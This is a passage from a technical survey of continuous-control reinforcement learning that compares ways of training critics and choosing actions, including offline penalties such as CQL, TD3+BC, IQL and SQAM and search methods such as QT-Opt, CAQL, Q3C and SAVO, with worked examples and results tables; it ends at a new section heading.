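Fujimoto and colleagues say that TD3's delay creates a two-timescale algorithm, which convergence proofs for linear critics often require. But in a two-timescale algorithm the ratio of the actor's speed to the critic's tends to zero, whereas a delay of two only halves that ratio, which then stays fixed if the learning rates are constant. TD3 is closer to the algorithms in single-timescale analyses, where a constant ratio is enough if it is below a threshold. Nobody knows how to compute that threshold for a neural network, and the theory gives no particular reason to choose a delay of two.

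The larger obstacle is that the critic may not converge. The proofs for linear critics assume that, for each policy, the critic would converge to a single solution if the policy stopped changing. But with shared weights and data from older policies, bootstrapping can diverge even for a fixed policy, as in Baird's counterexample, so slowing the actor can't prevent it. The critic's values were stable for the fixed policy on Hopper, which shows that divergence doesn't always happen in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee this result, and it comes from only one task.

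The actors in these analyses also have much less opportunity to exploit a critic than DDPG's. In the algorithms of Wu and colleagues and of Chen and Zhao, the critic estimates values only for states. The program executes an action, compares the reward and the value of the next state with what the critic predicted, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. Errors in the state values can still mislead the actor, but the critic can't lead it towards an untried action by overestimating that action's value. Hamza and Chen do use a critic with action values, but their data-collecting policy tries every action in every state repeatedly. All of these analyses assume a finite set of actions, where such coverage is at least possible.

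For a deep critic, it helps to split the error at an action into two parts:

$$e(s,a) = \big[Q_w(s,a) - Q_{\infty}(s,a)\big] + \big[Q_{\infty}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Here $Q_{\infty}$ is the critic that training would eventually reach if the policy and the data stopped changing, assuming one exists. Waiting can remove the first bracket, but the second remains however long the actor waits. Wu and colleagues' $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is similar to the second bracket, but it is an average over the states the policy visits and reflects only the limits of the critic's features. With a deep critic, the second bracket also includes errors at actions missing from the data.

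If the bump in the one-state example comes from such a gap in the data, more critic updates on the same data may not flatten it. With a delay of two, an actor that starts at 0.5 still reaches the false peak at 0.594, though it takes twice as many critic updates to get there.

In online training, a slower actor gives new data more time to arrive. If an error lasts for a thousand critic updates, the delayed actor moves only about half as far towards it. Exploration noise may produce actions near the overrated one in that time, and their rewards can correct the critic before the actor gets there. If the noise doesn't reach that far, the delay also postpones the correction, because the program doesn't try the overrated action until the actor reaches it. In offline training, the program never tries the action, so even a long delay brings in no new data to correct the error.

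## Penalizing the critic at the policy's own actions

Offline methods therefore need some other protection against overrated actions. Some lower the critic's value at the policy's action, and some flatten the critic's slope there. Others keep the policy's action close to the data, or train the critic by querying it only at actions in the data.

### Lowering the value

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the critic's loss. The method, CQL, minimizes

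$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_w(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_{a}\exp Q_w(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q_w(s,a)\Big].$$

The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a soft maximum, so minimizing it lowers the highest action values the most. The last term raises the values of the dataset's actions. When actions are continuous, the algorithm estimates the sum from sampled actions.

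A simpler version lowers the values of actions in proportion to how often the policy picks them. Suppose the critic stores a separate value for each action, the policy picks $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, and $a$ makes up a share $\beta(a|s)$ of the data. Each update then gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

If the policy picks two actions equally often and the data contain them 10% and 90% of the time, the rare action's value falls by $4\alpha$ and the common one's rises by $0.44\alpha$. The average value over the data doesn't change, but the average over the policy's choices falls by $1.78\alpha$. For a given $\alpha$, the cut depends only on the action's probabilities under the policy and in the data, so an accurate value falls as much as an inflated one.

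Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with measured discounted returns on three Hopper datasets. The table gives the predicted value minus the measured return. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy near the data.

| Dataset | CQL | Lower of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
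| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

A good policy on Hopper has a discounted value of about 320, so even taking the lowest estimate from 20 critics did not come close to controlling the values offline.

CQL's penalty can hurt performance when good actions are rare in the data. For a policy that always picks the expert's action, the formula lowers the value by $\alpha$ if that action makes up half the data, and by $99\alpha$ if it makes up 1%. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. Part of the drop may be due to having fewer expert examples.

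### Flattening the slope

A gradient-norm penalty adds

$$c_g\,\big\|\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=a_\pi}\big\|^2$$

to the critic's loss, where $a_\pi$ is the policy's action. It weakens the signal that leads the actor towards a false peak, but it also weakens a correct slope. At a very large $c_g$ the actor has almost nothing to follow.

Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*, avoided this with a different form of critic. Their method, Fisher-BRC, first fits a model $\mu(a|s)$ of how likely each action is in the data, and then writes the critic as

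$$Q_w(s,a) = O_w(s,a) + \log\mu(a|s).$$

Fisher-BRC writes the critic as $\log\mu$ plus a learned offset $O_w$, where $\mu$ is a model of the policy that produced the data, and penalizes only the slope of the offset. A strong penalty therefore leaves the actor following $\log\mu$, which pushes it toward the most common actions in the data. In the paper's tests, a penalty weight of 1 did better than the default of 0.1 on expert data and worse on mediocre data. With no penalty, the method collapsed on most tasks.

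Kostrikov and colleagues also built a one-state problem in which every recorded action lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and the best actions are at the two ends of that range. A penalty on the actor alone was hard to tune, because the maximum lay outside the data if the penalty was too weak and moved to the middle of the range if it was too strong. Fisher-BRC found the right actions over a range of penalty weights. However, the problem suits the method, because all actions outside the data have a reward of minus infinity and the form they chose for $\mu$ matches the shape of the reward.

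### Keeping the action near the data

TD3+BC leaves the critic's loss alone and adds behaviour cloning to the actor's objective. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the actor to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\lambda\,Q_w(s,\pi_\theta(s)) - \|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2\big],$$

with $\lambda$ equal to 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's values. The division keeps the balance between the two terms the same if all values double.

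Suppose the recorded action is 0.3 in the one-state example with the bumpy critic. The critic's value there is 0.91, so $\lambda$ is about 2.75. At an action of 0.5, the critic pushes the actor up with a slope of $2.75 \times 1.7 \approx 4.7$, and the cloning term pulls it back with a slope of only 0.4, so the actor still climbs to the false peak. To remove that peak, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.1, and the actor would then settle at 0.27 and mostly copy the data. An actor that starts at 0.3 does well with the usual $\lambda$ because it moves down to 0.08.

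On 15 datasets for simulated walking and hopping, TD3+BC's normalized scores summed to 979, compared with 764 for CQL and 595 for cloning alone. Training took 39 minutes, compared with over four hours for CQL. Without the cloning term, the algorithm failed on almost everything except some datasets of random actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that TD3+BC also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, as TD3 does, so the cloning term doesn't account for all of its performance.

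ReBRAC, from Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also puts a distance penalty in the critic's target:

$$y = r + \gamma\big(Q_{w'}(s',a'_\pi) - \beta_2\,\|a'_\pi - a'_{\text{data}}\|^2\big).$$

With $\beta_2 = 1$ and a recorded next action of 0.3, this subtracts 0.09 when the actor is at the false peak, where the critic is 0.50 too high. The size of the correction depends on the distance between the actor's action and the recorded one, not on the critic's error.

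ReBRAC averaged a score of 77 on six maze datasets, compared with 29 for TD3+BC and 58 for implicit Q-learning. But Tarasov and colleagues also used deeper networks, a higher discount factor on the mazes, and layer normalization in the critic, which can by itself stop values from diverging. The difference in scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of the extra penalty.

### Querying only recorded actions

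Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), removes the policy's action from the critic's target. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, on recorded actions alone, with the loss

$$\big|\eta - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_w(s,a) - V(s),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.9$, the loss weights errors nine times as heavily when $V$ is too low as when it is too high. If two recorded actions are equally common and have values of 0 and 10, $V$ settles at 9. As $\eta$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the best value among the recorded actions. The critic's target is then $r + \gamma V(s')$.

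IQL extracts a policy by imitating the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(b\,(Q-V))$ for some constant $b$ (*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, 2025). Neither critic training nor this imitation step evaluates the critic at unrecorded actions, so its errors there do no harm. An actor trained by gradient ascent on the finished critic loses this protection, because IQL's training does not correct the critic's values outside the data.

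### Sending the critic's slope through a flow policy

*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared all four kinds of protection inside one algorithm, SQAM. SQAM fine-tunes a flow policy, whose velocity field $v(s,X_t,t)$ turns noise $X_0$ into a finished action $X_1$ in ten steps, where $t$ is the flow time from 0 to 1. The critic scores only $X_1$, so SQAM has to compute how each earlier step should change.

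*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* carries the critic's gradient backwards through the flow. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the Jacobian of the pretrained velocity, which describes how a small change in $X_t$ changes the velocity. The computation required grows with the size of the policy and the number of steps.

Dong and colleagues averaged this Jacobian over batches of states and found that its largest entries lay on the diagonal. They therefore replaced it with a single number $c_t$ times the identity matrix. The backward calculation then has an exact solution:

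$$-\,t\,\exp\Big(2\int_t^1 c_u\,du\Big)\,\nabla_a Q_w(s,X_1).$$

They also dropped the exponential factor, since computing $c_t$ would bring back the cost. What remains, $-t\,\nabla_a Q_w(s,X_1)$, is the scalar adjoint. With SQAM's noise schedule, training the flow to match it moves the velocity towards

$$v_{\text{base}}(s,X_t,t) + \frac{1-t}{\lambda}\,\nabla_a Q_w(s,X_1),$$

averaged over the finished actions that go with the same $X_t$. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the policy within a set distance of the pretrained one.

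Every step of the flow now gets a push along the critic's slope at the finished action, so an error in that slope affects all ten steps in the same direction. The dropped factor may have given some protection against this. Suppose that one component of the pretrained policy's action follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $d$. For that component, the factor is

$$\frac{d^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2d^2}.$$

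Halfway through the flow, the exact calculation multiplies the critic's slope by 2 for a component with $d=1$ and by 0.04 for one with $d=0.1$. It thus gives almost no weight to the slope in directions where the data hardly vary, which are also the directions about which the critic has learned least. The scalar adjoint gives both components the same weight. In experiments, the two adjoints differed more in direction on robot-arm tasks than on walking tasks, and the scalar adjoint alone did poorly on some of the robot-arm tasks.

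### SQAM's penalty and its link to the slope

To control the critic where the policy uses it, SQAM adds

$$c\,\big(Q_w(s,a_\pi) - Q_w(s,a_{\text{data}})\big)$$

to the critic's loss, usually with $c = 0.3$. Each update lowers the value of the policy's action and raises the value of the recorded one. The algorithm has already drawn $a_\pi$ for the policy update, so the penalty needs no extra samples. With a separate value for each action, this is the simpler version of CQL with $\alpha = 0.15$. If the data never contain $a_\pi$, nothing in such a table would stop its value from falling forever. In a network, similar actions share weights, so the recorded actions nearby hold the value up.

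The penalty is closely related to the gradient-norm penalty. For a recorded action close to $a_\pi$, a first-order expansion gives

$$Q_w(s,a_{\text{data}}) \approx Q_w(s,a_\pi) + \nabla_a Q_w(s,a_\pi)^\top(a_{\text{data}} - a_\pi),$$

$$Q_w(s,a_\pi) - Q_w(s,a_{\text{data}}) \approx \nabla_a Q_w(s,a_\pi)^\top(a_\pi - a_{\text{data}}).$$

The value penalty reduces the critic's slope in the direction from the data to the policy's action. The gradient-norm penalty shrinks the slope in every direction and has no further effect once the slope is zero. The value penalty can go further and reverse the slope, so that the critic's values increase towards the data.

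The link does not hold at the top of a false peak. On the bumpy critic, with the policy at 0.594 and a recorded action of 0.3, the slope at the policy's action is zero, so the gradient-norm penalty no longer flattens the critic there. The values at the two actions still differ by $1.144 - 0.910 = 0.234$, and the value penalty continues to lower the peak.

### The four kinds compared

Dong and colleagues ran the comparison on cube-triple and cube-quadruple, two simulated tasks in which a robot arm rearranges cubes. They chose these tasks because the scalar adjoint alone fails on them. They ran each version with eight seeds and the best setting from a sweep.

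The value penalty gave the highest success rate on both. The gradient-norm penalty also helped, most clearly on cube-quadruple. ReBRAC's target penalty and an IQL-style critic performed about the same as no regularization. At its largest setting, the gradient-norm penalty hurt performance on several of the benchmark's ten task groups, and the IQL-style critic did worse than no regularization on most of them.

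This is a fair test of ways to train a critic for SQAM, but not of ReBRAC or IQL as complete methods. All versions kept SQAM's policy update, which follows the critic's slope at the policy's own action. IQL is designed to avoid following this slope, and the ReBRAC version left out the distance penalty on the actor. The IFQL baseline is closer to IQL's design because it picks the highest-valued of several actions from an imitation policy. It reached only 24% on cube-triple and 6% on cube-quadruple, so SQAM's policy update can't be the only reason IQL-style critics do badly on these tasks.

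On the full benchmark of 50 tasks, SQAM succeeded 75% of the time after offline training. The strongest baseline, TRQAM, which uses the exact adjoint, reached 68%. The gains were uneven:

| Group of five tasks | TRQAM | SQAM |
|---|---|---|
| Antmaze-giant | 41% | 62% |
| Humanoidmaze-large | 36% | 54% |
| Cube-triple | 50% | 72% |
| Cube-quadruple | 19% | 54% |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 99% | 85% |
| Cube-double | 81% | 58% |

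The penalty probably explains little of the improvement on the mazes, because it produced only small gains on walking tasks in the sweeps. SQAM also improved a large pretrained policy on a real two-armed robot. For example, successes at flipping a plastic bag rose from 15 to 25 out of 30 after offline and online training. Every robot run included the penalty, so its contribution there is unknown.

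### When the policy's action really is better

The penalty lowers the value of the policy's action whether or not the critic overrates it. In a one-step problem with two actions, for example, the better action might be worth 2 more but make up only 5% of the data. If the critic learns a separate value for each action and the policy always picks the better one, SQAM's usual penalty lowers that action's value by 2.85 and raises the other's by 0.15, so the critic ranks the worse action higher. The policy then shifts towards the worse action, which weakens the penalty on the better one, until the policy settles at picking the better action about 68% of the time. With an accurate critic and no penalty, it would pick that action every time.

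This drawback could matter a great deal in the cube tasks. Their data come from unstructured play, so a recorded action often has nothing to do with the goal, and a useful policy has to do better than the data. On cube-double, the penalty lowered the success rate, and Dong and colleagues switched it off there, based on running trained policies on two tuning tasks per group. Someone with only a dataset couldn't run those policies and would have had to guess whether the penalty would help.

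### Did critic error cause the failures?

Dong and colleagues propose that the scalar adjoint fails on the harder cube tasks because the critic is wrong at the policy's actions. If so, the penalty should help less with the exact adjoint, which uses the critic's slope less directly. They tested this on one task from each group, with four seeds. The penalty raised TRQAM's success rate by 18 points on cube-triple and 23 points on cube-quadruple. It raised SQAM's by 48.5 points on cube-triple and 78 points on cube-quadruple.

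A ceiling on TRQAM's scores is unlikely to explain the difference, because TRQAM without the penalty succeeded only 42% and 18% of the time on these two tasks in the main results. However, the two methods differ in more than the adjoint. SQAM trains on freshly noised versions of the finished action instead of the states the flow passed through, and on cube-quadruple it also has to stay closer to the pretrained policy.

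Even a clean version of this test would not show why the penalty helps. The scalar adjoint is an approximation that could push the policy in a bad direction even with a perfect critic. A penalty that pulls the slope back towards the data would then help by compensating for the approximation, and would help the exact adjoint less. The penalty might also help by restraining the policy. Kumar and colleagues proved that, when each action has its own separate value, their similar penalty is equivalent to maximizing the return estimated from the data minus a term that grows as the policy departs from the data's actions. SQAM already limits the policy's distance from the pretrained policy, but that is a different limit, and the comparison did not include a version with a direct distance penalty on the actor.

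The study never compares the critic's values with measured returns, so its evidence for critic error is indirect. Because the benchmark runs in simulation, researchers could restore a state and measure the true values of both the policy's action and the recorded one. If critic error caused the failures, the critic trained without the penalty should overstate the advantage of the policy's action over the recorded one on cube-triple and cube-quadruple. If its estimate is about right, the penalty must be helping in some other way.

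## Searching for the critic's maximum compared with training an actor to find it

DDPG trains an actor because searching for the critic's best action in every state is slow. Several later methods still use a search, either alone or combined with a trained network. A good search finds actions that the critic scores higher than the actor's action, but those actions are better only if the critic's scores are accurate.

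It helps to keep two gaps apart. The optimization gap is how far the chosen action $c$ falls short of the critic's own maximum, which Jain and colleagues call the actor's suboptimality:

$$\delta = \max_a Q_w(s,a) - Q_w(s,c).$$

The value gap is how far the true value of the action $c$ falls short of the best available. By the earlier bound, it is at most $\delta + e(c) - e(a^*)$, where $e$ is the critic error and $a^*$ is the action with the highest true value. A stronger search reduces $\delta$, but it may move to an action with a larger error $e(c)$, which can widen the value gap.

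With the bumpy critic, a search over all actions always returns the false peak at 0.594, which gives a value gap of 0.353. A gradient-trained actor reaches that peak only from some starting points, so its average value gap is about 0.09 if it starts at random. If the bump were real, the search would always find the best action, and an actor stuck at 0 would lose 0.144 in value.

The strength of the search can also vary. Suppose a program draws candidates uniformly from the range and keeps the one the critic scores highest. The average true value of the chosen candidate is 0.67 with one candidate, 0.86 with ten and 0.65 with a hundred. Ten candidates usually include one near 0 but often miss the narrow top of the bump, while a hundred almost always include one there.

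### The cross-entropy method

QT-Opt, a robotic grasping system from 2018, has no actor and chooses actions by the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows a random search. Van de Wiele, Warde-Farley and colleagues ran a version of QT-Opt in *Q-Learning in Enormous Action Spaces via Amortized Approximate Maximization* (2020).

1. The program draws 100 actions uniformly from the allowed range, and the critic scores them.
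2. It keeps the ten with the highest scores and fits a normal distribution to each component of the action.
3. It draws 100 new actions from those distributions, and repeats the scoring and fitting for three rounds in all.

The search returns the highest-scoring action it finds. In the one-state example, the ten best actions in the first round typically include about six near 0 and four on the bump. The distribution fitted to them therefore has a mean of about 0.25, between the two peaks, and a standard deviation of about 0.29, wide enough to cover both. Later rounds shift toward the bump because the critic's scores are highest there, and the search almost always ends near 0.594.

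The method doesn't need the critic's slope, so fine ripples in the critic's values can't stop it, but it is slow. In *Q-Learning for Continuous Actions with Cross-Entropy Guided Policies* (2019), Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues timed one episode of HalfCheetah at 6.3 seconds with two rounds of search per action and 10.1 seconds with four, compared with about 2.35 seconds with a trained actor.

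Random search also becomes less effective as the number of joints grows. With 21 joints, only about one in two million uniformly random actions has every torque in the correct half of its range. QT-Opt largely failed to learn Van de Wiele and colleagues' humanoid tasks, which have at least 21 action components.

### Exact maximization

Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *CAQL*, showed how to find the maximum exactly when the critic consists of rectifiers. Let $h$ be the input to one rectifier and $z = \max(0,h)$ its output, and suppose $h$ always lies between $M^- < 0$ and $M^+ > 0$. A variable $\zeta$, which may only be 0 or 1, records whether the rectifier is on. The constraints

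$$z \ge h, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \le h - M^-(1-\zeta), \qquad z \le M^+\zeta$$

then reproduce the rectifier. If $\zeta = 1$, $z$ can be neither below nor above $h$, so it equals $h$. If $\zeta = 0$, it can be neither below nor above zero.

Writing these constraints for every unit turns the search into a mixed-integer program, in which everything is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers return an action that provably maximizes the critic. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of rectifiers. Ryu and colleagues used a critic with only 48 rectifiers, which still allows about 280 trillion on-off combinations. A solver can normally rule out most of these without checking them individually. They also cut episodes from 1,000 steps to 200.

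The experiment compared exact maximization with gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method. In all three versions, a separately trained network chose the actions during evaluation, so the comparison mainly tests the maximization in the critic's targets. Each return in the table is an average over 320 runs (32 combinations of settings with ten seeds each). The table also gives the allowed range of each action component.

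| Task and range | Exact | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ±1 | 352 | 252 | 242 |
| HalfCheetah, ±0.25 | 341 | 234 | 240 |
| HalfCheetah, ±0.5 | 395 | 436 | 378 |
| Ant, ±0.25 | 362 | 389 | 393 |
| Humanoid, ±0.1 | 327 | 235 | 228 |
| Humanoid, ±0.25 | 267 | 364 | 309 |

Exact maximization clearly helped on Hopper. On Humanoid, it helped with the narrow range and hurt with the wide one. When each method used its best settings, exact maximization still scored lower than gradient ascent on the wide range (460 versus 623), but it no longer scored higher on the narrow one.

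Ryu and colleagues suspect that their small critic was too inaccurate on the harder tasks for its exact maximum to be a good training target. The reversal on Humanoid fits this, since a wider range contains more actions whose value the critic can overestimate. But they didn't measure the critic's errors, and the acting network could also explain the results. If that network chooses actions below the critic's maximum, the targets are based on better actions than the program takes. The values would then be too high for the policy in use, even if the critic were right about every action.

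They also varied the number of gradient steps in the search. One version took a single step per search and another took 200. A third stopped when further steps gained little. Its stopping threshold was loose while the critic's temporal-difference error was large, and it tightened during training. They reasoned that finding an exact maximum is wasted effort while the critic is still inaccurate.

| Task | 1 step | Adaptive (average steps) | 200 steps |
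|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 360 | 441 (46) | 371 |
| HalfCheetah | 729 | 897 (91) | 838 |
| Ant | 421 | 364 (86) | 373 |
| Humanoid | 500 | 716 (89) | 690 |

A single step did worst on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. It reached the highest score on Ant, but then its performance fell sharply. The adaptive version beat 200 steps on three of these tasks, always by less than the spread between runs. The results suggest that a search can be too weak, but they don't show that 200 steps were too many.

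### Learning where to search

Van de Wiele and colleagues' own algorithm, amortized Q-learning, trains a proposal network to suggest actions. On control tasks, it draws 100 candidate actions from this network and another 400 uniformly, then uses the one with the highest critic value. It trains the network to make that action more likely, with a bonus for randomness so that the network doesn't settle too early. "Amortized" means that the network stores the results of past searches, so each new search can start from good guesses.

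They tested it on 39 simulated control tasks, where it had the highest average return, ahead of QT-Opt and D3PG (a distributed version of DDPG). Most of its advantage came from tasks with many action components. On the humanoid tasks, it was competitive with D3PG.

That version allowed only five torques per joint. A version with a learned proposal and continuous torques failed on the tasks with the most components, and purely uniform search over the same five torques largely failed on the humanoids. Neither the learned proposal nor the coarse grid was enough alone. The comparison with QT-Opt therefore supports combining the two, but it can't show how much a better search contributes on its own.

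In another experiment, on two maze tasks with 3,528 possible actions, exact Q-learning evaluated every action and amortized Q-learning evaluated 600 candidates. Amortized Q-learning reached a higher final score on both tasks. Van de Wiele and colleagues suggest that the randomness of its partial search improved exploration, or that it overestimated values less, but they tested neither explanation.

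*Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević, 2024) presents a similar algorithm called QMLE. It also stores the best next action found so far with each transition in the replay buffer. When QMLE samples the transition again, it uses the current critic to compare that action with the new candidates.

They compared budgets of 2 and 1,000 candidates per search. In the main text they call the effect on final performance negligible, but in the appendix they report that the larger budget improved performance. In both places they say that reusing earlier results makes up for much of the smaller budget. A search with two new candidates per visit can become quite thorough over many visits, so we can learn little from this test about what a weak maximizer does. When they removed the trained predictor and kept only two uniformly sampled candidates,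 performance dropped significantly, particularly with more action components.

### Building a critic with an easy maximum

Another approach restricts the critic's form so that no search is necessary. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, introduced Q3C, which revives an idea from 1993. For each state, one network outputs a set of actions $\hat a_i$, called control points, and another gives each of them a value $\hat Q_i$. The critic's value at any other action is a weighted average,

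$$Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat Q_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{|a-\hat a_i|^2 + c\,(\hat Q_{\max} - \hat Q_i)},$$

where $c$ controls the smoothing. An average can't exceed the largest value in it. At the control point with the largest value, the weight becomes infinite and the critic equals that value exactly. The program therefore finds the maximum by comparing the control points.

For example, with control points at 0 and 0.6, values of 1 and 0.64 at those points, and $c = 0.1$, the critic's value is 1 at 0, 0.85 at 0.3 and 0.67 at 0.6. The smoothing raises the value at 0.6 slightly above 0.64, but it never affects the maximum.

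Q3C also uses a loss to spread its control points apart. Without this loss, the points bunched near the edges of the action range, and the return on HalfCheetah fell from 9,469 to 5,283. Korkmaz and colleagues kept TD3's two critics and target smoothing, and compared Q3C with TD3 over ten seeds. In the restricted tasks, only actions inside certain spheres have any effect, which gives the true value several peaks.

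| Task | TD3 | Q3C |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 | 9,469 |
| Walker2d | 4,771 | 3,977 |
| Ant | 5,168 | 3,698 |
| Restricted Hopper | 1,407 | 1,974 |
| Restricted HalfCheetah | 2,277 | 4,358 |
| Restricted inverted pendulum | 783 | 1,000 |

Q3C's critic has a maximum that is easy to find, but this gave it no advantage over TD3 on the ordinary tasks, and it did clearly worse on Ant. Q3C scored higher than TD3 on all three restricted tasks, although the difference on restricted Hopper is only about one standard error. On restricted HalfCheetah, an older method whose critic is quadratic in the action scored even higher, at 4,867. That critic can have only one peak, so TD3's low score on this task doesn't necessarily mean that its actor was stuck on the wrong peak of its own critic.

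Q3C removes the gap between the chosen action and the critic's maximum, but the critic can still have false peaks. If the critic overrates a control point enough to rank it highest, Q3C chooses that action. Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that interpolation might limit overestimation in offline training, but they leave this to future work.

### Actors that maximize too weakly

Jain and colleagues focus mainly on actors that stop at a poor local peak when the critic correctly assigns a higher value to another. Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a task with one state, two action components and two real peaks in the reward. The critic learned the rewards accurately, yet the deterministic policy gradient always led to the lower peak. QMLE also ended at the lower peak when it searched only very close to its current action, but it reached the higher one when it also considered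 candidates sampled uniformly.

SAVO, the algorithm that Jain and colleagues developed, uses several actors in sequence.

1. An ordinary actor climbs the critic and outputs an action $a_0$.
2. The algorithm defines a surrogate, $\Psi_1(s,a) = \max\{Q(s,a),\,Q(s,a_0)\}$, which raises every lower value to the level of $a_0$. Any peak below that level disappears.
3. Another actor, which receives $a_0$ as an input, climbs the surrogate and outputs $a_1$.
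4. The next surrogate flattens everything below the better of $a_0$ and $a_1$, and so on for each further actor.
5. The program uses whichever of the proposed actions has the highest critic value.

The actor has no gradient to follow where a surrogate is flat. SAVO therefore trains a network to approximate each surrogate, fitting it only at the actor's proposal and at the best action found. The approximation is smoother and can give the actor a gradient in those flat regions.

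Jain and colleagues prove that an exact surrogate never has more local peaks than the one before it. They also argue that choosing the highest-valued proposal improves the policy, but this requires the critic to match the true action value. On the bumpy critic, an actor at 0 produces a surrogate that is flat except between about 0.55 and 0.63. The only peak left is the false one, so a second actor that finds it makes the result worse.

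Across seven tasks with ten seeds each, SAVO did better overall than TD3, several independent actors, sampling around one actor's output, and the cross-entropy method. The tasks included restricted locomotion and recommending one of 10,000 items. In a test on simulated robots, adding actors raised the return from 1,108 to 3,517 and the time per action from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds. On ordinary locomotion tasks, where one actor was already enough, SAVO brought no real gain.

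SAVO also leaves out TD3's target smoothing, and putting it back lowered performance. This makes sense if the narrow peaks in these tasks are real. Without smoothing, however, SAVO combines a stronger maximizer with less protection against narrow errors, which would be risky where the critic is unreliable.

### Maximizing in the target and when acting

An algorithm needs an action in the critic's target and another to execute, and it can choose them in different ways.

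| Method | In the target | When acting |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, TD3 | Actor | Actor |
| QT-Opt | Cross-entropy search | Cross-entropy search |
| CAQL | Exact or approximate search | Trained network |
| Amortized Q-learning | Best of 500 candidates | Best of 500 candidates |
| QMLE | Best of 100 candidates | Best of 1,000 candidates |
| Cross-entropy guided policies | Cross-entropy search | Search in training, then a trained network |
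| Q3C | Best control point | Best control point |
| SAVO | Best of several actors' actions | Best of several actors' actions |

When a search picks an overrated action to compute a target, bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. In the simple model of the bias, a search that doubles the upward bias per backup from 0.05 to 0.1 also doubles the lasting bias, from 4.95 to 9.9.

An agent that executes an overrated action loses true value in that state, but the overestimate does not directly enter any training target, and in online training the result can help correct the critic. Searching hard for the critic's maximum when acting can therefore help training, even if it lowers returns for a while. The search does not have this benefit after training or in offline learning.

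The choice of target action also changes what the critic learns. Lim, Joseph and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Expert*, point out that DDPG's target evaluates the current actor, so it uses the critic's true maximum only if the actor has found the maximizing action. A weak actor produces low targets, but they are appropriate for evaluating that actor. If the target uses the true maximum, the critic instead learns the return the best policy would get, regardless of how the program acts.

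Lim and colleagues train their actor to keep up with such a critic. For each state, the actor samples actions, keeps roughly the top 20% by critic value and makes them more likely, which applies the cross-entropy method gradually over training. Their convergence analysis assumes that the actor learns faster than the critic, the reverse of the usual two-timescale arrangement.

Tavakoli and colleagues gave QMLE different search budgets for computing targets and choosing actions, mainly to limit computation. With 256 transitions per batch, 100 candidates for each target require 25,600 critic evaluations per update, whereas QMLE searches for an action to execute at most once per step. They add that a moderate budget in the target might reduce overestimation, but they didn't test this.

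Simmons-Edler and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to compute the critic's targets and collect data, and trained a network to imitate the method's choices. The network acts only after training, so its mistakes don't affect what the critic learns. It slightly outperformed the search and was three to six times faster. They expected the network to average out some of the search's random noise. Averaging could also do harm. If a search alternated between peaks at 0 and 0.594, the network would learn an action near 0.3, in the valley between them.

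Simmons-Edler and colleagues also froze a trained critic and trained new networks on it, either to imitate the search or to follow the critic's gradient. The gradient-trained networks were less reliable across learning rates and batch sizes, which they attribute to local maxima. But they report only returns, so the failed networks may have stopped short of the critic's maximum or found actions whose values the critic overestimated.

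Jain and colleagues ran another test with a fixed critic. They trained SAVO with three actors, then removed all but the original one. The return dropped substantially, although the critic hadn't changed, so on that task the actions with higher scores really were better. They had chosen the task for its difficult value landscape, and the critic had learned from data that all three actors helped collect. Singh found the opposite for contrastive critics in a test with a point moving in a plane, where the actions chosen with those critics became worse as the number of candidates grew.

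These tests show that a stronger maximizer can help with one fixed critic and hurt with another. Researchers could repeat Singh's other test, which executed the chosen actions from restored simulator states, on a standard walking task with increasingly strong searches. If the measured returns fell while the critic's values kept rising, the search would be exploiting the critic's errors.

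## Gradient ascent compared with picking the best of several candidates

A strong search over the whole action range will find the critic's false peaks, but an offline method can restrict the search to actions that resemble the data. In best-of-N selection, a policy trained by behaviour cloning proposes $N$ actions in each state, and the program executes the one the critic scores highest. The critic never changes the cloned policy. In gradient ascent, the critic's gradient trains the actor to choose actions with higher scores, usually with a penalty that keeps the actor near the data.

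### What each method needs from the critic

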